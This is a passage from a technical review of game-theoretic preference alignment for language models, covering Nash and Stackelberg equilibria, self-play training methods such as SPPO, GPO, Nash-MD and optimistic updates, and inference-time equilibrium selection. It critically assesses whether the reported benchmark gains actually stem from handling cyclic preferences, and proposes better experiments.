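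Pásztor and colleagues consider a user who can reject a response and ask for another. In a symmetric cycle, the Nash policy gives each response a third of the time, so the user's favourite appears within two draws 56% of the time and within three draws 70% of the time. With a Leader and a Follower, the figures are 67% and 100%. The gap can be wider in an uneven cycle. In the worked example, a user whose favourite is B would see it within three draws from the Nash mixture only 37% of the time, while the Follower always gives B as the third response.

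Much of this advantage comes from not repeating a rejected response. A chatbot that drew from the Nash mixture but skipped responses the user had already seen would also show all three in three draws. The Follower's replies reflect what most raters prefer to the last response, but the user who rejected that response may not share the raters' preference.

### Following the preferences from one response to the next

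*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* finds the Nash objective too pessimistic, because it prepares the policy for the worst possible opponent. Its alternative moves repeatedly from one response to another and favours moves to responses that raters prefer. From response $x$, the chance of moving to response $y$ is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\gamma\,[P(y\succ x)-1/2]}$$

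where $\gamma$ controls how strongly preferences guide the moves. The paper also allows other measures of preference, such as log odds. After many moves, the share of time spent on each response settles down, and these shares are the solution. With a reference policy that gives A, B and C equal chances, the worked example comes out as follows:

| Strength $\gamma$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.5% | 30.9% | 32.6% |
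| 10 | 39.4% | 28.1% | 32.5% |
| approaching infinity | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

For $\gamma=1$, this is almost identical to the Nash equilibrium with $\beta=1$. The paper proves that the two methods agree closely whenever the preferences, on the scale used for the moves, are nearly differences between scores. In that case, both methods also produce policies close to the one that a scalar reward would produce.

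As $\gamma$ grows, preferences count for more and the chain no longer matches the Nash equilibrium. It goes from A to C to B and back to A, spending equal time on each regardless of the sizes of the majorities. In the Nash equilibrium, those sizes determine the mixture.

The chain can also rarely visit a response that beats all the others. When D beats A, B and C 51% of the time each and $\gamma=100$, the chain spends less than 0.01% of its time on D. From A it nearly always moves to C, which beats A by more than D does, and for the same reason it moves from C to B and from B to A. Nash learning without a penalty always gives D, and so does the Leader in Stackelberg learning. If D instead beats C only 49% of the time, the Leader still chooses D because its worst-case win rate is 49%, compared with 40% for A, but the Nash equilibrium gives D zero probability.

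## Training to the equilibrium and what it gains

A few lines of algebra give the equilibrium for three responses. A language model can write far too many responses for that, so developers approach the equilibrium by repeated play. They repeatedly compare the policy's responses with an opponent's and train the policy to win more often. The opponent is usually the policy itself. The simplest version of this method never converges if preferences are cyclic.

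### Why self-play circles

Suppose three responses beat one another like rock, paper and scissors, so the equilibrium policy chooses each a third of the time. A policy that mostly chooses rock loses to one that chooses paper. If each round trains the policy all the way to the best reply to its previous version, it switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock.

Smaller steps do not cure this. A standard gradual update makes each response more likely the more often it beats the current policy:

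$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t)}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If rock is slightly too common, paper gains. By the time rock is back to a third, paper is too common, and scissors starts to gain. Starting close to the equilibrium with $\eta=0.5$, the policy needs about 44 rounds to go round once, and it ends up 57% further from the equilibrium than it began.

The policy moves away in every round, not just on average. The equilibrium $\pi^*$ wins exactly half the time against any policy in this game, so the change in its divergence from the policy is

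$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t)=\log\sum_y\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta[P(y\succ\pi_t)-1/2]}\;\ge\;0$$

The right-hand side cannot be negative, because the exponential function is convex and the policy's average win rate against itself is one half. It is zero only if every response wins equally often.

The average of all the policies approaches the equilibrium if the steps are small enough. But to use that average, a developer would have to store every policy and pick one at random for each answer.

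### A pull towards the reference policy

Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues proposed, stops the spiral by playing against a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. ("MD" stands for mirror descent, the family of gradual updates to which the formula above belongs.) Each round has two steps, where $\beta$ is again the penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$\tilde\pi_t(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)}$$

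In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference policy, the first step multiplies a small deviation from the equilibrium by $1-\eta\beta$ and the second multiplies it by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2/12}$. With $\eta=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the deviation shrinks by 5% and then grows by 1%, so the policy gets about 4% closer each round. With $\beta=0.01$, the first step shrinks the deviation too little, and the policy spirals outward unless the steps are smaller. Munos and colleagues proved that, with suitably shrinking steps, the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, so no averaging is necessary. That equilibrium has a weaker guarantee than that of the original game.

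Their experiment used summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger language model as the judge. They varied the weight of the reference policy in the opponent from 0 (pure self-play) to 1 (always playing against the reference policy). Weights between 0.125 and 0.375 worked best. This supports mixing self-play with the reference policy, but it provides little evidence about cycles, because a mixed opponent can also make training more stable when preferences are transitive.

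An experiment with image models shows that this kind of training can help even without cycles. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) derives its method from Nash learning. The method compares the policy with its previous version and pulls the policy towards both that version and the reference model. For each prompt, the model generated eight images, and five automatic scorers ranked them. The images with the best and worst average ranks became the preferred and rejected examples. An average rank is a single score, so these preferences could not contain a cycle among the eight images.

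The method still did better than an online version of DPO, which pulls only towards the reference model. Averaged over the five scorers, the method's win rate against the original model was 1.5 to 5.0 points higher than DPO's on all three test sets, for both image models. The same scorers supplied the training signal and the test results, so the gain may not reflect what people prefer. The gain came from the choice of anchor, not from cyclic preferences.

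### Scoring responses against the policy's own samples

*Self-play preference optimization* (SPPO) applies the gradual update to a real language model. In the setup that *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* uses, one round goes as follows:

1. The current policy writes five responses to each prompt.
2. A preference model compares the responses with one another, and each gets its average win rate.
3. Training adjusts the policy so that $\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_t(y)\big)$ comes as close as possible to $\eta$ times the amount by which the win rate exceeds one half.

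With $\eta=1$, a response that wins 70% of the time should become about 1.2 times as likely. The same update circles in rock-paper-scissors, and its guarantee applies only to the average policy. But in practice, developers run a few rounds and use the last policy.

General Preference Optimization (GPO), from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replaces the win rate with the average log odds. A response that wins 99% of the time then scores much higher than one that wins 90%, though their win rates differ by only nine points. If the preference model is a Bradley-Terry model, the average log odds equal the response's reward minus the average reward of the samples.

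Averaging removes the cyclic part of the preferences within each round. In the earlier triad with log odds of 0.6 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.3 for C over A, the average scores are 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C, counting a score of 0 for each response against itself. The scalar rewards that HodgeRank finds, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, have the same differences. GPO would therefore make the same update without the cyclic part of these comparisons. The same is true of SPPO, with margins in place of log odds. Cycles can affect these methods only from one round to the next, when the policy writes different responses and each response's average changes.

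Swamy, Dann and colleagues, in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), tested a method of this type on preferences known to be intransitive. They trained controllers for simulated robots by comparing several of a controller's own attempts and rewarding each attempt by the share of comparisons it won. The method learned more efficiently than methods with a reward model and also worked with intransitive preferences. This is good evidence that self-play can handle cycles that an experimenter builds in, but it doesn't show that the preferences used to train language models contain enough cycles for this to matter.

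### Optimistic updates

Self-play overshoots because each round reacts to a policy that is about to change. An *optimistic* update anticipates the change by assuming that the win rates will move again as they just did:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta\,[2P(y\succ\pi_t)-P(y\succ\pi_{t-1})]}$$

In rock-paper-scissors, if paper's win rate has just fallen from 60% to 55%, the update treats it as 50%. Near the equilibrium with $\eta=0.5$, the policy still circles, but each cycle now brings it 37% closer instead of taking it 57% further away. The update doesn't need a pull towards a reference policy, so the policy approaches the equilibrium of the original game.

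In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved that this works if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability and $\eta$ is below 1, or below a higher limit if no preference is unanimous. The policy may oscillate at first, but the bound on its divergence from an equilibrium then shrinks by a constant factor each round. Unlike an earlier proof, theirs does not require the equilibrium to be unique.

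The condition on the equilibrium implies that every possible response wins exactly half the time against the equilibrium policy. The condition fails if any single response loses to all the others, as a string of random characters would, or beats all the others. The theorem therefore covers a cycle such as A, B and C on its own, but not the full set of texts that a language model could write.

The guaranteed speed also depends on $\varepsilon$, the smallest probability in the equilibrium. Other things being equal, halving $\varepsilon$ divides the guaranteed rate by 8 and multiplies the main bound on the initial period by 64. Chen and colleagues believe their bounds are loose, but rare responses do recover slowly. A response with a probability of one in a million and a win rate of 60% needs about 230 rounds at $\eta=0.5$ to reach a probability of 10%.

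Their simulations used random preference games with 10 responses, or 100 when a neural network represented the policy. In the smaller games, the optimistic method converged at the predicted kind of rate. In the larger ones, it still did better than the five alternatives. SPPO failed to converge, possibly because the researchers allowed only ten training steps for each update. They did not have the resources to train a language model, so these results don't show whether the method would help one.

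### One algorithm, two kinds of preference model

To see what a cyclic preference model adds, one can keep the training algorithm fixed and change only the model that scores the responses. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the policy. The researchers trained it for three rounds with SPPO or GPO, using either a Bradley-Terry model or the embedding model as the scorer. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4-Turbo's answers as the baseline. Because judges tend to favour long answers, the benchmark also reports a *length-controlled* win rate, which adjusts for differences in length. These are the results after the third round, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge as well:

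| Scorer size | Algorithm | Scorer | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | before training | – | 23.34% | 23.07% | 1,959 |
| 2B | SPPO | Bradley-Terry | 42.12% | 40.01% | 2,136 |
| 2B | SPPO | Embedding | 45.61% | 36.06% | 2,498 |
| 2B | GPO | Bradley-Terry | 44.20% | 42.21% | 2,151 |
| 2B | GPO | Embedding | 48.25% | 37.74% | 2,582 |
| 8B | SPPO | Bradley-Terry | 40.92% | 42.55% | 1,948 |
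| 8B | SPPO | Embedding | 41.64% | 39.45% | 2,385 |
| 8B | GPO | Bradley-Terry | 38.56% | 40.37% | 1,969 |
| 8B | GPO | Embedding | 41.54% | 38.98% | 3,249 |

Over all three rounds, the embedding model had a higher raw win rate than the Bradley-Terry model in all 12 comparisons, but a higher length-controlled win rate in only two, both after the first round. With the 8B scorers and SPPO, the embedding model's raw lead of 0.7 points amounts to about six of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and its answers were 22% longer.

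A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave much higher win rates but the same pattern after the third round. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the policy with the longest answers scored 7.54, down from 8.03 before training. Its Bradley-Terry counterpart scored 8.26.

The paper suggests that the embedding model may score answers higher for covering several aspects of a prompt, but a scorer that simply favours length would also produce these results. When the researchers adjusted GPO's updates for response length and trained for one round with the 2B scorers, the length-controlled rates were 45.55% with the embedding model and 45.51% with Bradley-Terry. The embedding model therefore has no visible benefit beyond longer answers, and these results give no evidence that its ability to represent cycles helped.

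*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* repeated the SPPO comparison with newly trained scorers. After three rounds, the embedding model was ahead on the length-controlled rate by 0.2 points with the 2B scorers and 0.6 with the 8B ones. It was three to four points behind in the earlier study, so the result probably depends more on details of training than on cycles.

### From the scalar part to the cyclic part

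The same paper introduces *dynamic self-play*, which changes the preference model as training proceeds. In round $t$, it weights the hybrid model's scalar part $s_T$ and cyclic part $s_C$ as follows:

$$s_t=\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt t}\Big)s_T+\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt t}\Big)s_C$$

With $\lambda=1$, the policy first learns from the scalar part alone, and the cyclic part comes in gradually. This is meant to establish general quality before adding finer distinctions. If the number of rounds grew and the steps shrank accordingly, the average policy would approach the equilibrium of the full hybrid model.

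After three rounds with a 2B scorer and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, dynamic self-play reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0. SPPO reached 43.00% with the hybrid model, 40.25% with the embedding model and 40.08% with Bradley-Terry. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, dynamic self-play reached 46.8%, while SPPO reached 43.6%, 42.1% and 40.9% with the same three models. With the 8B scorers, dynamic self-play led by less than a point on AlpacaEval and by 0.1 points on Arena-Hard, and its MT-Bench score fell from 8.07 before training to 7.86.

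In the first round, when the cyclic part has a weight of zero, dynamic self-play had the highest length-controlled rate of the four methods with both scorers. With the 2B scorer it reached 40.33%, compared with 39.72% for SPPO with the full hybrid model and 37.35% for SPPO with Bradley-Terry. If cycles were responsible for the gains, dynamic self-play should have trailed the full hybrid model in that round. Most of its final lead over Bradley-Terry was therefore present before any cyclic preferences entered training. The scalar part may be better because the hybrid model learned it alongside the cyclic part, or because dynamic self-play doubles the scalar part's weight in the first round.

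The paper also tried other values of $\lambda$ with the 8B scorer. The following table adds the weights that each value implies:

| $\lambda$ | Scalar weight in rounds 1, 2, 3 | Cyclic weight in rounds 1, 2, 3 | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.00, −0.41, −0.15 | 3.00, 2.41, 2.15 | 37.27% |
| −1 | 0.00, 0.29, 0.42 | 2.00, 1.71, 1.58 | 38.66% |
| 0 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 40.62% |
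| 1 | 2.00, 1.71, 1.58 | 0.00, 0.29, 0.42 | 41.90% |
| 2 | 3.00, 2.41, 2.15 | −1.00, −0.41, −0.15 | 40.15% |

The researchers conclude that starting with the scalar part is better. But $\lambda=1$ also gives the cyclic part less weight than $\lambda=-1$ in every round, so the advantage may come from using less of the cyclic part and not from the order.

At the extreme value $\lambda=2$, the cyclic part has a negative weight throughout, so training pushes the policy against every cyclic preference the model has learned. The result was only half a point lower than with the constant weights, although the raw win rate fell by two points. At the other extreme, $\lambda=-2$, the scalar part has a negative weight throughout, yet the policy still improved on its starting rate of 33.13%. A purely cyclic signal favours no response overall, so the supposedly cyclic part must contain some ordinary information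 about quality, which fits the earlier finding that its vectors do not average to zero.

### Choosing the equilibrium at inference time

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and compute an equilibrium for each prompt. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) proposes two ways to do this. *Best-of-Nash* samples several responses from the model, has a preference model compare every pair, solves the resulting game exactly by linear programming, and returns a response drawn from the equilibrium. *Nash Mirror Descent* finds an approximate equilibrium through gradual updates, similar to the optimistic updates. With 64 responses, both methods need 2,016 comparisons per prompt.

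They prove that no policy can beat the result of Best-of-Nash by a margin of more than $3\varepsilon C$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the typical error of the preference model and $C$ is at least as large as the number of possible responses. No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The bound is very weak for a language model. Even with only 1,000 equally likely responses, it rules out no possible margin unless the typical error is below about 0.03 percentage points.

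The experiments are more informative because they include a control that makes no use of the equilibrium. It takes the same 64 responses and the same comparisons and returns the response with the highest average win rate. A model judge compared the chosen responses with a reference answer, on 100 prompts from each dataset, counting a draw as half a win:

| Dataset | Unselected response | Highest average win rate | Best-of-Nash |
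|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% |

The control achieved between 88% and 96% of the improvement. The remaining one to three points are one to three prompts out of 100, so they could easily be due to chance. Hosseini and colleagues report that in 73.8% of their samples, the response with the highest average win rate also beat every other response. Both methods return the same response in those samples, so at most 26.2% of all samples can have required a mixture.

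In another test, they trained a Bradley-Terry model and a pair-input model on the same data and used each to choose among 128 responses. Best-of-Nash with the pair-input model won 68% of the time, compared with 64% for the response with the highest Bradley-Terry reward. This comparison changes both the preference model and the selection rule. The pair-input model might judge better because it sees both responses together, and the test lacked a control that used the same model but chose the response with the highest average win rate.

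They also compared these methods with Nash-MD training, using a 0.6-billion-parameter model. One pass of training raised the model's win rate from 34.2% to 41.5%. Without training, Best-of-Nash reached 50.5% and Nash Mirror Descent 52.0%, but both had to generate 64 responses for every answer. The experiment does not show that cycles had anything to do with Nash-MD's improvement.

### What would show a gain from cycles

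None of these gains can yet be attributed to handling cycles. Benchmarks with one fixed opponent are also poorly suited to detecting such a gain, because each response has a single expected win rate against that opponent. The best strategy is to write the response with the highest rate, even if preferences among the responses are cyclic.

Such a benchmark can even penalise the equilibrium. In the earlier example, raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 70% and C to A 60%. If the benchmark's opponent always writes B, a policy that always writes A scores 90%, while the equilibrium policy scores 50%. No opponent can score above 50% against the equilibrium policy, but a test with one opponent can't measure this advantage.

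Using a model judge adds another problem because a policy may learn preferences that its scorer and the judge share but people don't. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* compared GPT-4o-mini with a human evaluator on 500 AlpacaEval pairs and found that they agreed on 442. That is reassuring about individual verdicts, but it doesn't show whether the model or the evaluator has cyclic preferences.

A better experiment would cross two kinds of scorer with two kinds of opponent. One scorer could represent cycles, and the other would have the same capacity but could not represent them, like the one-plane embedding model confined to half a circle. With each scorer, the developer would train one policy against its own current responses and another against a fixed set of responses saved from before training. Every response has a single average score against the fixed set, so cycles cannot influence the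 policy trained against it. Updating the opponent might help for other reasons, but those should apply to both scorers. If updating helped more with the scorer that can represent cycles, that would be evidence of a gain from cycles.

Training would have to continue for much longer than three rounds, with answer lengths held roughly equal. People should then judge each policy's answers against those of many opponents, including some trained specifically to beat it. The prompts should include some with a majority cycle confirmed by repeated human judgments and some with a clear ranking. A gain from cycles should appear as a higher worst-case win rate on the prompts with cycles and largely disappear on those with a clear ranking.

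The inference-time methods need no training, so they allow an easier first test. A researcher could generate 64 responses to each of several thousand prompts and keep only the prompts where no response beats all the others. People would then compare responses drawn from the equilibrium with several different opponents, and do the same for the responses with the highest average win rate. If the equilibrium did not have the better worst-case win rate even on these prompts, there would be little reason to expect a benefit from training a policy towards it.
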